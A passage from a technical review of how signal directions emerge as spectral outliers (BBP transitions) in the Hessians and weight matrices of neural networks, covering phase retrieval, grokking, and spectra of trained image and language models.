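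Lampinen and Ganguli's simulations with 100 inputs and 50 outputs matched the theory closely, including for students with random initial weights, which learned slightly later but reached the same lowest error. Nonlinear students went through the same stages but started to overfit earlier. Lampinen and Ganguli think this is because a noise direction in a nonlinear network can grow by sharing hidden units with a strong signal the network has already learned.

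## Signal directions in the curvature of the loss at a random start

Before any training, the same theorem also applies to the Hessian of the loss at a random starting point, which is another large random matrix. This Hessian can have an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the signal, even when the gradient at that point contains almost no information about the signal. If the loss curves downwards along this eigenvector, gradient descent can follow it towards the signal.

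### Phase retrieval

Researchers usually study this effect in phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements that have lost their sign. It arises in imaging, for example, where intensity is easier to measure than phase. In the simplest version, the signal is a unit vector $v$ in $D$ dimensions, and each example pairs a Gaussian input $x$ with the label $z^2$, where $z = v\cdot x$. The student has a unit weight vector $w$ and outputs $\hat z^2$, where $\hat z = w\cdot x$. Fitting the student is the same as training a single-layer network with a quadratic activation (*Phase Retrieval*, 2022).

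For the loss $(\hat z^2 - z^2)^2$ and unlimited data, the average loss is

$$4\,(1-m^2), \qquad m = w\cdot v .$$

The slope is zero at $m=0$ because $v$ and $-v$ produce the same labels, so the gradient there points towards neither. The second derivative is $-8$, so the loss falls as $w$ moves from there towards either one. A random $w$ in 1,000 dimensions has $m$ of about 0.03 and a slope of about 0.25 along $v$. As $D$ grows, the slope vanishes but the curvature stays at $-8$. In the terms used for a single gradient step, this target has information exponent 2.

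*Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020) summarises what is possible with limited data. Below $\alpha = 0.5$, no method does better than guessing. Above $\alpha = 1$, exact recovery is possible with unlimited computing time, and above $\alpha = 1.13$ an efficient algorithm called approximate message passing achieves it.

### The Hessian as a weighted covariance matrix

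On $\alpha D$ examples, the Hessian with respect to $w$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$H = \frac1D\sum_{\mu=1}^{\alpha D} f_\mu\,x_\mu x_\mu^\top, \qquad f = \frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\hat z^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Keeping $w$ at unit length subtracts the same number from every eigenvalue, so it does not affect whether an outlier exists. If every $f_\mu$ were 1, $H$ would be an ordinary sample covariance matrix with a Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

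For the loss above, each example has weight $f = 4(3\hat z^2 - z^2)$. At a random start, $\hat z$ and $z$ are unrelated, so examples with a large $z^2$ have a low or negative weight on average. These examples have a large component along $v$, so the curvature along $v$ is lower than in other directions. With few examples, some random directions also have low curvature by chance, and they can hide the signal.

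The threshold follows from the leave-one-out argument that gave the Marchenko–Pastur law. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the average of $1/(\lambda-\lambda_i)$ over the eigenvalues of $H$. The bulk satisfies

$$\frac1g = \lambda - \alpha\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{f}{1-fg}\right],$$

and an outlier along the signal must satisfy

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{f\,z^2}{1-fg}\right].$$

Because $f$ depends on $z$, the equations have a common solution below the bulk when $\alpha$ is large enough. If $f$ did not depend on $z$, the factor $z^2$ would average to one, the equations would contradict each other, and no outlier could exist. In the usual case, the threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which the common solution meets the edge of the bulk, where $1/g^2 = \alpha\,\mathbb E[f^2/(1-fg)^2]$.

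### Bad minima that become unstable

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues first applied these equations to the places where gradient descent gets stuck. They ran gradient descent from random starts in up to 16,384 dimensions, and the loss fell to a plateau. At $\alpha = 6$ the runs stayed there, at 12 some escaped, and at 18 and 24 the loss quickly went to zero. Students trained on random labels settled at the same plateau, so a student can reach it without learning anything about $v$.

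Physicists call the minima on this plateau threshold states. According to the theory of disordered systems, they are the most numerous minima, and the lower edge of their Hessian's bulk is exactly zero. An outlier below the bulk is therefore negative as soon as it appears, and its eigenvector is the only direction in which the loss curves down. At a random start, the bulk includes both negative and positive eigenvalues, so the loss also curves down in many directions unrelated to the signal.

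In one run with $D = 2{,}048$ and $\alpha = 10$, the smallest eigenvalue separated from the bulk when the loss reached the plateau level, and the loss then fell to zero. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also examined the Hessian at that moment for sizes from 512 to 8,192. Above a certain $\alpha$, the gap between the two smallest eigenvalues opened and the lowest eigenvector began to overlap with $v$. The overlap varied most between runs at that $\alpha$, and the variation was greater in larger systems, as expected at a phase transition.

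Predicting the threshold requires the joint distribution of $z$ and $\hat z$ on the plateau. An approximate replica calculation gave a critical $\alpha$ of 13.8, but in simulations with 32 to 8,192 dimensions, most runs succeeded before $\alpha$ reached about 7. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues could not explain the gap.

### Informative at the start, uninformative later

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, a paper now titled *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization*, explain much of the gap by following the Hessian from the start of training. They divide the loss by $a + z^2$, where $a$ is a positive constant, so that

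$$f = \frac{4\,(3\hat z^2 - z^2)}{a+z^2}.$$

This weight never falls below $-4$, so the bulk has a definite lower edge. For $a = 1$, the Hessian at a random start has an informative outlier when $\alpha$ exceeds 1.13. This threshold matches the message-passing one only by coincidence, because the Hessian's threshold changes with $a$. On the plateau, the outlier appears only when $\alpha$ exceeds 6.55, or 6.9 by the replica method.

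Between 1.13 and 6.55, the outlier is present at the start and disappears during the descent. The formula for $f$ suggests why. At the start, examples with large $z^2$ have the lowest weights. As the student fits the labels, $\hat z^2$ approaches $z^2$, and $f$ approaches $8z^2/(a+z^2)$, which is largest for those examples. The curvature along $v$ therefore rises relative to the other directions. A student can fit many labels without learning $v$. For $a = 0.01$, *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (2026) finds local minima whose outputs match the labels very well although the weights have no overlap with the signal.

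Whether the student finds $v$ then depends on whether its overlap with $v$ becomes large before the downward direction disappears. The overlap starts near $1/\sqrt D$ and grows roughly as $e^{ct}/\sqrt D$, where the constant $c$ depends on the downward curvature, so it takes a time of about $\ln(D)/(2c)$ to become large. That is $2.8/c$ for 256 dimensions, $4.5/c$ for 8,192 and $6.9/c$ for a million. The downward direction disappears after a time that does not depend on $D$, which is 3 in the paper's units for $\alpha\approx5.05$. In infinitely many dimensions the overlap never becomes large in time, but in a few thousand it can reach a sizeable value first.

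This happened in one run at $\alpha = 3.1$ in 2,048 dimensions. The student reached a plateau with an overlap of about 0.4, where the loss still had a downward direction, and then recovered $-v$ exactly. Minima with zero overlap are stable at this $\alpha$. Across sizes from 256 to 8,192, the $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate increased with $\log D$, consistent with the argument.

Bonnaire and colleagues also removed the early advantage. They kept $w$ perpendicular to $v$ for 60,000 steps, until $w$ reached the plateau, and then lifted the constraint. Success now required a much larger $\alpha$, which no longer changed with $D$.

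| Constant $a$ in the loss | Outlier at a random start | Outlier on the plateau | Success after the constrained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 | about 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 4.65 | about 4.5 |

The constrained experiment supports the explanation, but for $a=1$ the result is still a full unit below the prediction. Bonnaire and colleagues do not resolve this discrepancy. The table also shows that a loss can be better at the start but worse on the plateau.

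Starting at the Hessian's lowest eigenvector instead of a random point makes full use of the early curvature. For $a=1$, this recovered the signal exactly when $\alpha$ was above about 2.14. When $\alpha$ was between 1.13 and 2.14, the student ended with a partial overlap, so there are also minima that trap it at nonzero $m$.

### A wider student needs less data

Annesi and colleagues studied how the number of hidden units changes the threshold at the random start. Their student averages the squared outputs of $N$ units, and their teacher averages those of $N^*$ units. Both numbers stay fixed while $D$ grows. The Hessian now has $ND$ rows, but the same kind of calculation applies.

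In a wide student, the average of many random squared outputs is almost the same for every example. In a student with one unit it varies widely, and this variation adds noise to the weights $f$. With very many units the weights depend on the labels alone, and the threshold becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{N^*(a+1)}{2}.$$

As $a$ goes to zero, this threshold approaches $N^*/2$. Annesi and colleagues note that this matches the limit below which no method beats guessing, even though the Hessian was not designed for detection. At $a = 0.1$ and one teacher unit, the threshold falls from 2.16 for a single student unit to 0.55 for a very wide student.

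Width also changes the type of transition. In the standard theorem the overlap grows continuously from zero at the threshold. In a wide student it jumps. Once the transition has this form, the equations of Annesi and colleagues reduce to

$$\alpha = \frac{N^*}{2}\left(\frac1N\,\mathbb E\frac{1}{a+3\Lambda} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb E\frac{1}{a+\Lambda}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the average of $N$ squared standard Gaussians. For $a=1$ and one teacher unit, a student with a single unit still has a continuous transition, so the formula does not apply and its threshold is the 1.13 found by Bonnaire and colleagues. For wider students, this formula and the formula of Annesi and colleagues for the overlap give the other rows of the table.

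| Hidden units in the student | Threshold $\alpha$ | Squared overlap just above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| very many | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Adding a second unit to the student gives almost all of the reduction in data, while the jump keeps growing with width. For a very wide student, the squared overlap just above the threshold is $a/(a+5)$, so although a loss with small $a$ needs the least data to reveal the signal, the eigenvector is then only weakly aligned with it.

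Annesi and colleagues found that adding units can slightly raise the threshold near the width at which the transition becomes discontinuous. Their calculation covers only the starting point, and they leave open how width affects the instability of the plateau, which matters more for gradient descent in very high dimensions.

### Why the overlap can jump

Whether the overlap jumps depends on how quickly the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero at the edge of the bulk. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, explain this for a symmetric noise matrix with an added signal $s\,vv^\top$. An outlier sits where $g(\lambda) = 1/s$, and its squared overlap with $v$ is

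$$q^2 = -\frac{1}{s^2\,g'(\lambda)}, \qquad -g'(\lambda) = \int\frac{\rho(x)}{(\lambda-x)^2}\,dx .$$

Suppose the density $\rho$ vanishes like $d^{\nu}$, where $d$ is the distance to the edge. Near the edge, the integrand then behaves like $d^{\nu-2}$. If $\nu\le1$, which includes the usual square root ($\nu=1/2$), the integral is infinite and the overlap starts from zero. If $\nu>1$, the integral is finite and the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value.

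This is easy to check with a diagonal noise matrix whose entries lie between 0 and 1 with density $3(1-x)^2$. At the edge, $g = 3/2$ and $g' = -3$, so the threshold is $s = 2/3$, and the squared overlap jumps from 0 to 0.75 there.

Weighted covariance matrices can have such thin edges when extreme weights are rare and there are few examples per dimension. In the phase retrieval Hessian, a weight close to the minimum requires an example with a very large $z^2$, which is exponentially unlikely for Gaussian inputs, so for small $\alpha$ the density at the lower edge decays faster than any power. With more data, the density has the usual square-root edge. The overlap jumps if the outlier emerges before the square-root edge appears, and grows continuously if it emerges later.

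Thin edges also let the signal's eigenvalue stand out early in finite matrices, because few noise eigenvalues lie near the edge and the most extreme one falls well inside the theoretical bulk. In the diagonal example with 1,000 rows, the largest noise eigenvalue is typically 0.9 instead of 1. By the linear estimate of Bocchi and colleagues, the outlier then appears at about $s = 0.53$, some 20% below the threshold. The width of this early region shrinks as $D^{-1/(\nu+1)}$. They confirmed the predicted scaling on two families of matrices with $\nu=2$, averaging over 10,000 samples for each point.

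For $\nu = 2$ that is $D^{-1/3}$, the same rate as the critical window of the ordinary transition. Inside the window, the overlap here stays sizeable as the matrix grows and varies strongly from one sample to the next, whereas in the ordinary case it shrinks towards zero.

For the exponentially thin edge of the Hessian, the distance shrinks only as $1/\log D$. Annesi and colleagues' simulations with a single student unit agreed well with theory for losses with a continuous transition, but for losses with a jump, the signal appeared at a clearly smaller $\alpha$ than predicted. They extrapolated the overlap to zero to estimate the $\alpha$ below which all information disappears, and this limit always fell as they added units. Adding units may therefore help in practice even where it slightly raises the infinite-size threshold.

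Bocchi and colleagues suggest that gradient descent in wide networks can use this early region to find the signal. Their experiments examine only eigenvectors, so the suggestion still needs to be tested in training runs. The early successes in Bonnaire and colleagues' work have a different cause, because the initial transition is continuous for $a=1$ and one unit.

### Two phases of training

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang derive the Hessian along the actual training path, whereas Sarao Mannelli and colleagues assumed that gradient descent ends up in threshold states, which is not exact in general. Montanari and Wang train the first layer of a two-layer network on a target that depends on a few directions, using the same examples at every step.

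The target's directions can be divided into easy and hard ones. Suppose the label is a symmetric function of two input coordinates, such as their product. Swapping the coordinates reverses the sign of $z_1-z_2$ but leaves the label unchanged, so this direction is hard, like $v$ in phase retrieval. The direction $z_1+z_2$ is in general easy.

The network can learn the easy directions in a fixed number of steps, however large $D$ is. During these steps, its overlap with the hard directions stays at zero in the large-$D$ limit, although it already overfits the examples somewhat. The gradient then becomes small, and further progress depends on the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian. The network can escape this low-gradient region along a hard direction only if the Hessian has a negative outlier whose eigenvector overlaps with that direction.

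For a wide network, Montanari and Wang prove that the lowest eigenvalues come, up to an error of order $1/N$, from one $D\times D$ block for each hidden unit. The block for unit $j$ is a weighted covariance matrix with weights

$$f_\mu = \ell'\big(y_\mu, f(x_\mu)\big)\,\varphi''(w_j\cdot x_\mu + b_j),$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, $\varphi$ is the activation function and $b_j$ is a bias. The theory requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the rectifier.

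After several steps, the weights $w_j$ depend on the same examples that make up the Hessian, which complicates the analysis. Montanari and Wang show that this dependence leaves the bulk unchanged and affects only outliers, which they compute. For every training time, they obtain a critical number of examples per dimension. Its limit for long times is the threshold they call $\delta_{NN}$, written here as $\alpha_{NN}$.

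Montanari and Wang prove the transition in the Hessian. The claim that it also determines whether gradient descent learns the hard directions is a hypothesis, because leaving the starting region takes a time proportional to $\log D$, and their proof does not cover times that long. They tested the hypothesis on phase retrieval with a single hidden unit, using the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of the rectifier, and the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors. They ran 60 trials at each setting with $D$ from 1,000 to 4,000 and counted a run as successful when the cosine between $w$ and $v$ exceeded one half. The success rate rose near the predicted threshold of about 6.0.

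Starting the network from the best known spectral estimate of $v$ reduced the data it needed about fivefold. The estimate itself works above $\alpha = 0.5$, one-twelfth of the network's threshold. Both methods use weighted covariance matrices, but the weights in the spectral method are chosen to reveal the signal, while those in the network's matrix depend on its loss, its activation function and its training so far.

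### Grokking without weight decay

The two phases also produce grokking. In a single run with $D = 5{,}000$ and $\alpha = 17.5$, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the unit remained almost perpendicular to $v$. Later the unit turned towards $v$, and the test loss fell to the level of the training loss. Both settled at about 0.6, since one GeLU unit cannot reproduce a parabola.

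According to this account, grokking occurs only above $\alpha_{NN}$, and the delay grows as $\alpha$ approaches the threshold from above, because the negative outlier becomes weaker. Far above the threshold, the delay is hard to notice because the student overfits little in the first phase.

Kim attributed grokking to weight decay slowly removing leftover initial noise. Montanari and Wang's loss has no weight decay, so their delay must have another cause. Varying the weight decay at fixed $\alpha$ would help distinguish the two explanations. If weight decay causes the delay, halving it should roughly double the delay, whereas the time to escape along a negative outlier should depend mainly on $\alpha$ and only logarithmically on $D$.

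### Outliers that appear during training

Training can destroy an informative outlier in phase retrieval, but it can create one in classification. In *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025), Ben Arous, Gheissari, Huang and Jagannath study inputs drawn from several Gaussian clusters, with a signal-to-noise ratio that sets how far apart the clusters are. They prove that for a range of ratios just below the threshold at initialisation, the Hessian starts without an informative outlier and acquires one shortly into training. The outlier's eigenvector points partly towards the mean of a class. For strong enough signals and $k$ classes, the spectrum then consists of this single outlier, a small group of $k-1$ eigenvalues, and the bulk. They calculate the Hessian on fresh data, which avoids the dependence that Montanari and Wang had to handle.

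*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) shows that stochastic gradient descent moves into the space spanned by the Hessian's outlier eigenvectors. In a two-layer network, this alignment occurs within each layer. On a task with four hidden clusters, the first layer's outlier space has two dimensions, and the second layer's has four when training finds an optimal classifier.

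Training converges to a suboptimal classifier with a probability that does not vanish in high dimensions. In these runs, the Hessian has fewer outlier directions than there are clusters, but the weights still align with those directions. Alignment between the weights and the Hessian's top eigenvectors is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the whole task.

### Noise from the sample instead of the weights

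In the weight matrix, the bulk comes mostly from the random initial weights, and training makes the signal stand out by adding it to the weights or by shrinking the noise. The Hessian's bulk comes from the finite sample. With unlimited data, the curvature in phase retrieval would be the same in every direction perpendicular to $v$ and $w$, and the lower curvature along $v$ would always be visible. More examples per dimension narrow the bulk, whereas more training steps can make the signal easier or harder to see.

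An outlier in the weights reflects a change that has already happened, while a negative outlier in the Hessian indicates a direction in which the weights can move next. The student may not have moved along that direction at all. In phase retrieval, the student's weight matrix is a single row, so no outlier can appear in it, but its Hessian has $D$ eigenvalues and a sharp threshold.

The Hessian's threshold can control whether learning starts, which the weight threshold did not. In the two-layer linear network with small weights and unlimited data, the signal grew exponentially from a chance overlap, and the outlier in the weights did not affect this growth. Phase retrieval also starts from a chance overlap, but on the plateau the overlap grows only if the Hessian has a negative outlier. The number of examples then determines whether learning starts, and the size of the outlier and the logarithm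 of $D$ determine how long it takes.

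## What the spectra of real networks show

The models so far specified both the noise and the signal, but in a trained network only the weights are known. Researchers therefore compare the weights with a random matrix and treat the differences as candidates for what the network has learned.

### Mostly random, with some large singular values

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney popularized this comparison with a 2018 preprint, *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They found a scale that separated signal from noise in smaller or older networks, but a power-law tail in the large networks of the time.

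Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested how random the bulk is. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10. In the second hidden layer, most singular values still followed a slightly adjusted Marchenko–Pastur law after training, and a few larger ones lay above its upper edge. The gaps between neighbouring singular values matched the law for random matrices, both in this network and in larger ones trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and VGG19.

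They then tested whether the entries of each singular vector follow a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$, as the entries of a random unit vector in $m$ dimensions do. Most vectors passed, and only those with the largest singular values failed. In networks trained in the lazy regime, every vector passed, as expected if these networks learn without producing outliers.

A layer can pass all these tests and still contain everything the network has learned. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that has copied a random teacher perfectly, so its weights look random because the teacher's do. They argue that the tests work for image classifiers because the rule these networks learn fits in a low-rank matrix.

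### Removing the bulk

If the bulk is only noise, deleting it should not reduce accuracy. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) tested this in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* by setting singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measuring accuracy. In one convolutional layer of a network trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, they could remove about 90% of the singular values before training accuracy dropped sharply. With random labels, training accuracy dropped sharply after about 30% were removed. Memorised labels therefore occupy intermediate singular values, smaller than those that encode the general rule.

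In the first hidden layer of a fully connected network, the singular vectors looked nonrandom when their singular values were above 2.3, close to the fitted bulk edge of about 2. About 146 of the 1,024 singular values (14.3%) were above this threshold. That is far more than the few signals assumed in the BBP theorem, even though the task has only ten classes.

Staats and colleagues also corrected the large singular values, which noise pushes upwards. Inverting the outlier formula gives the original signal strength:

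$$\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac12\left[y + \sqrt{y^2 - 4r}\,\right], \qquad y = \frac{z^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 - r .$$

For a layer with $r = 1/3$ and $\sigma = 1$, the bulk ends at 1.58. An outlier at 1.65 corresponds to a signal of strength 1.04, well inside the bulk.

Removing small singular values and shifting large ones raised test accuracy by up to 6% in networks trained with wrong labels, but it did not help networks trained far beyond the point of fitting every label. Staats and colleagues think signal and noise had mixed in the spectra of the networks trained longer. The widening bulk in the theory of limited data would have a similar effect. This filtering also did not improve VGG19 on its test images, so the gains seem to depend on label noise.

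### Following the spectrum during training

You can't tell from a finished network whether the outliers appeared when learning began. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) follows the eight largest singular values of one layer through 800 batches of CIFAR-10 training. The layer started with no outliers, and a stochastic equation closely reproduced the paths of all eight values up to the heavy-tailed regime. Because the equation uses gradient information from the same run, it describes how outliers grow but doesn't predict when they should appear.

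*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, depending on how a network trains, its spectrum stays unchanged, becomes a bulk with one outlier, or develops a heavy tail. The networks with heavy tails generalised best. In one of them, the top 100 singular vectors had aligned with the directions on which the target depended, so a search for a single isolated outlier would have missed most of the alignment.

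In an experiment that bears more directly on timing, Xu trained small transformers to check whether brackets balance (Dyck-1) or to turn commands into sequences of actions (SCAN), and tracked the ratio of the two largest singular values of the query matrix. All six runs with weight decay grokked, and none of the six without it did.

| Task | Ratio when test accuracy first passed 95% | Ratio at the end of training |
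|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1, three runs | 1.09 to 1.19 | 1,756 to 3,187 |
| SCAN, three runs | 1.02 to 1.11 | 6.3 to 12.4 |

The most conspicuous feature of the final spectrum, an isolated top singular value, appeared only after the networks had generalised, as weight decay shrank the other singular values. A BBP transition could still have happened earlier, because the ratio of the top two singular values would also be near one if both were outliers of similar size.

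### Checkpoints of language models

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied language models with the architecture of OLMo 2, an open model family. They trained three one-billion-parameter models, on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens of text, and also studied released models trained on trillions of tokens.

The spectra of the weights initially followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra of the attention heads had a power-law tail. From 100 billion tokens on, they had outliers and several narrow peaks that neither law describes. The feed-forward blocks kept a power-law tail, although a power law fitted it less well as the models improved.

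Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. The evidence that it is necessary is weak because all their trained models had one. The tail was already present at the smallest budget, so the checkpoints don't show what the spectrum looked like when learning began.

In their later experiments, they continued training a model on specialised text, such as mathematics, and its singular values hardly moved. When they put the old singular values back into the adapted matrices, quality did not change. The model had learned by rotating its singular vectors, especially those near the narrow peaks. Spectral measures of individual heads, such as how well a power law fitted, predicted which heads mattered about as well as a random ordering did.

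*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) reports a related pattern in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. Early in pretraining, the vector of singular values became nearly parallel to its final value, while the weights were still far from their final values. However, this measure is insensitive to outliers. If a 1,000 × 1,000 random matrix gains an outlier at two and a half times the bulk edge, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.996. A BBP transition could therefore occur while the spectrum appears stable by this measure.

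### A test on photographs of faces

Park, Bocchi and colleagues tested their phase diagram on UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 face photographs labelled with age, each represented by 12,288 numbers. They trained a network with 256 ReLU units and one output to predict age, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 for 300 epochs. They varied the step size and the initial variance and recorded the final test error.

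The error was low only in the middle of the map. The paper labels the region of large steps paramagnetic and the two lower corners disordered, and takes the map as evidence that the BBP description holds for real data. But it describes no calculated boundary to compare with the map, and its formulas do not directly supply one because they assume inputs of equal variance and a teacher with many outputs.

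Ordinary limits on training could produce a similar map. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its steps are too large and is unfinished after 300 epochs if they are too small. In a two-layer network, very small initial weights also slow the start of training, and very large ones produce a random output that training must first remove.

The upper boundary is the easiest to explain this way. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 with a mean near 0.5, the average image alone gives the inputs an eigenvalue of about $12{,}288 \times 0.25 \approx 3{,}000$. A linear layer would then diverge at step sizes above roughly $2/3{,}000$, compared with 2 in the idealised model. Park, Bocchi and colleagues report that training fails to converge at the largest step sizes.

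The better evidence comes from comparing networks trained from different random seeds. They took the top $k$ right singular vectors of the first layer from two seeds, collected them in the columns of $V_k^a$ and $V_k^b$, and measured

$$q_k = \frac1k\,\big\lVert (V_k^a)^\top V_k^b \big\rVert^2 ,$$

which is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about $k/D$ if they are unrelated. With 12,288 inputs, ten unrelated directions give 0.0008.

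In the disordered region, $q_k$ stayed at chance level for every $k$. When the steps were too large, only the leading direction agreed between seeds. In the low-error region, the overlap became substantial over a wide range of $k$ and grew during training. A network with three hidden layers gave similar results, although only its first layer could be examined.

Viewed as images, the leading singular vectors showed facial features in the low-error region, looked like noise in the disordered region, and resembled the main principal components of the photographs when the steps were large. Park, Bocchi and colleagues explain this resemblance by assuming that the error signal fluctuates at random under large steps. Each update is then a random vector times an input photograph, so the accumulated updates inherit the covariance of the photographs.

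This rules out the simplest alternative, that well-trained networks agree only because each has copied the leading principal components. But the comparison matched the first singular vector with the first component, the second with the second, and so on, so a mixture of several components would score low.

Networks trained from different seeds on the same photographs also share that sample's noise. With about 1.6 examples per input dimension, as here, the one-step theory with a hyperbolic tangent target predicts that this noise, identical for every seed, makes up 40% of the squared length of the gradient's main direction. Training each seed's network on different photographs would separate agreement due to the rule from agreement due to shared noise, and shuffling the ages would show how much agreement remains when there is no rule to learn.

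The experiment therefore shows that successful networks develop a common set of input directions, but not that these directions emerge at a BBP threshold or that the error starts to fall when they do.

### Outliers with and without the teacher

Coeurdoux and colleagues ran more controlled tests, in which they knew the teacher. They reused the data of their linear model, with 500 inputs, 500 examples and a rank-one linear teacher, now of strength 15. One student was a two-layer network with hyperbolic tangent units. The other was a single attention layer, which computes

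$$\hat Y = (W_V X)\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta\,(W_K X)^\top (W_Q X)\big).$$

The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much weight each example receives, and the value matrix $W_V$ determines what the layer outputs. The constant $\beta$ sets how uneven the attention is. As in the linear model, the eigenvalues of each matrix plus its transpose were tracked and averaged over 30 runs. An eigenvalue counted as an outlier only if it lay clearly beyond the most extreme one in runs without a teacher.

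| Matrix | Outliers | Squared overlap with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network, first layer | appear at $\tau\approx0.5$, gone by 20 | 0.34 at $\tau=7$ |
| Tanh network, second layer | appear at $\tau\approx0.5$, gone by 20 | 0.38 at $\tau=7$ |
| Attention, value | present from $\tau=2$ to 50, gone by 300 | 0.47 at $\tau=10$ |
| Attention, query | weak signal that decays slowly | about 0.23 |
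| Attention, key | present | chance level, 0.002 |

Outliers appeared and then disappeared in the tanh network, as the linear theory suggests, but at a signal strength where the theory predicts they persist. In the one-layer linear model with the same data, the outliers of any teacher stronger than about 6.6 remain permanently once they appear. In the tanh network, the outliers of a teacher of strength 15 had disappeared by $\tau = 20$.

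The overlaps in the table reach at most about one half. The first layer learns a rank-one matrix that maps the teacher direction $v$ to a hidden direction fixed by the second layer's random weights. Adding the transpose of such a matrix gives two outliers, one positive and one negative, that share the overlap equally. Coeurdoux and colleagues checked this by starting the second layer as the identity matrix, which made the hidden direction equal to $v$, and the first layer's negative outlier disappeared.

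The outliers orthogonal to the teacher, mentioned earlier, were in the key matrix. The key matrix's gradient passes through the softmax, and neither the left nor the right singular vector of the component it learns is aligned with $v$. This component may still help the layer decide which examples to attend to, but anyone who only counted outliers would mistake it for the teacher.

### Is the threshold vacuous for language models?

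Xu's claim that the threshold is "vacuous" is about a matrix of ten successive updates to a whole language model. Each update is the difference between consecutive sets of weights, so the initial weights cancel and the noise in the matrix comes from minibatches. The claim therefore doesn't apply to when a signal emerges from a layer's initial weights.

There is also a problem with the numbers. For $m$ updates of $p$ parameters, Xu's threshold is

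$$s_c = \nu\,\big(p\,(m-1)\big)^{1/4}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{Bp}},$$

where $\nu$ is the noise in each parameter and $B$ is the batch size. Xu inserts $\eta = 0.001$, $B = 20$, $p = 1.6\times10^8$ and $m = 10$ and gives a threshold of 0.2 to 1.5. The formula actually gives $3.4\times10^{-6}$. The printed range is about 60,000 to 440,000 times larger. Setting $\nu$ equal to the step size, which is roughly how far the Adam optimiser can move a parameter in one step, would give 0.19, near the lower end of the printed range.

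The ratio of the smallest singular value to the threshold is easier to interpret because, when the matrix contains only noise, the noise level cancels and the ratio is about 65, as calculated earlier.

| Model | Lowest ratio | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 41 windows | 22.9 | 56.3 | 63.1 |
| TinyStories model, 72 windows | 8.0 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| Pure noise | 65 | 65 | 65 |

If Xu estimated the noise from the spread of the updates themselves, the ratio can't exceed 65, and a window reaches 65 only when all ten singular values are equal. The windows furthest above the threshold would then be those that look most like noise, so these ratios can't show that every direction is signal.

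If the updates were pure noise, their neighbouring singular values would be almost equal. Xu found that the largest ratio between neighbours averaged 1.73 for GPT-2 and 2.17 for the TinyStories model, so one or a few directions do stand out. Xu also accepts that the threshold could matter when training is very noisy.

### Heavy tails

The BBP theorem assumes a bulk with an edge, but many trained weight matrices have no clear edge. People who apply the theorem to trained weights often acknowledge this. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) separates signal from noise at the Marchenko–Pastur edge but calls that threshold "only approximate". *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) models weights as noise plus a low-rank signal but does not claim that trained vision transformers have this form.

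It is also uncertain whether the tails are true power laws. Thamm and colleagues used the Hill estimator, which should be constant over a range of large singular values if a power law holds. They found no such range in most of their image classifiers. Borodin and colleagues measured the distance between the spectrum and the best-fitting power law, and found good fits in language models early in training. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different networks and different tests.

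The shape of a matrix also affects the measurement. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) warns that ignoring shape can misrepresent how well a layer has trained. Before training, with $\sigma = 1$, the squared singular values range from 0 to 4 in a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix and from 0.25 to 2.25 in a 4,000 × 16,000 one.

A few very large weights can also produce outliers. A single entry of size $s$ is a rank-one matrix of strength $s$, so it creates an outlier if $s > \sigma r^{1/4}$. In a 512 × 512 layer with $\sigma = 1$, a single weight must be about 23 times the typical size to do this.

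Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix tests whether an outlier comes from large entries or from the pattern among the weights, because it keeps the size of every weight but destroys the pattern. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) derives the condition under which an outlier caused by large entries survives the shuffle. An outlier that disappears must have depended on how the weights were arranged, as a learned low-rank signal does. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses outliers called "Correlation Traps" as a warning that a network has begun to overfit, so an outlier may be a sign of overfitting rather than successful learning.

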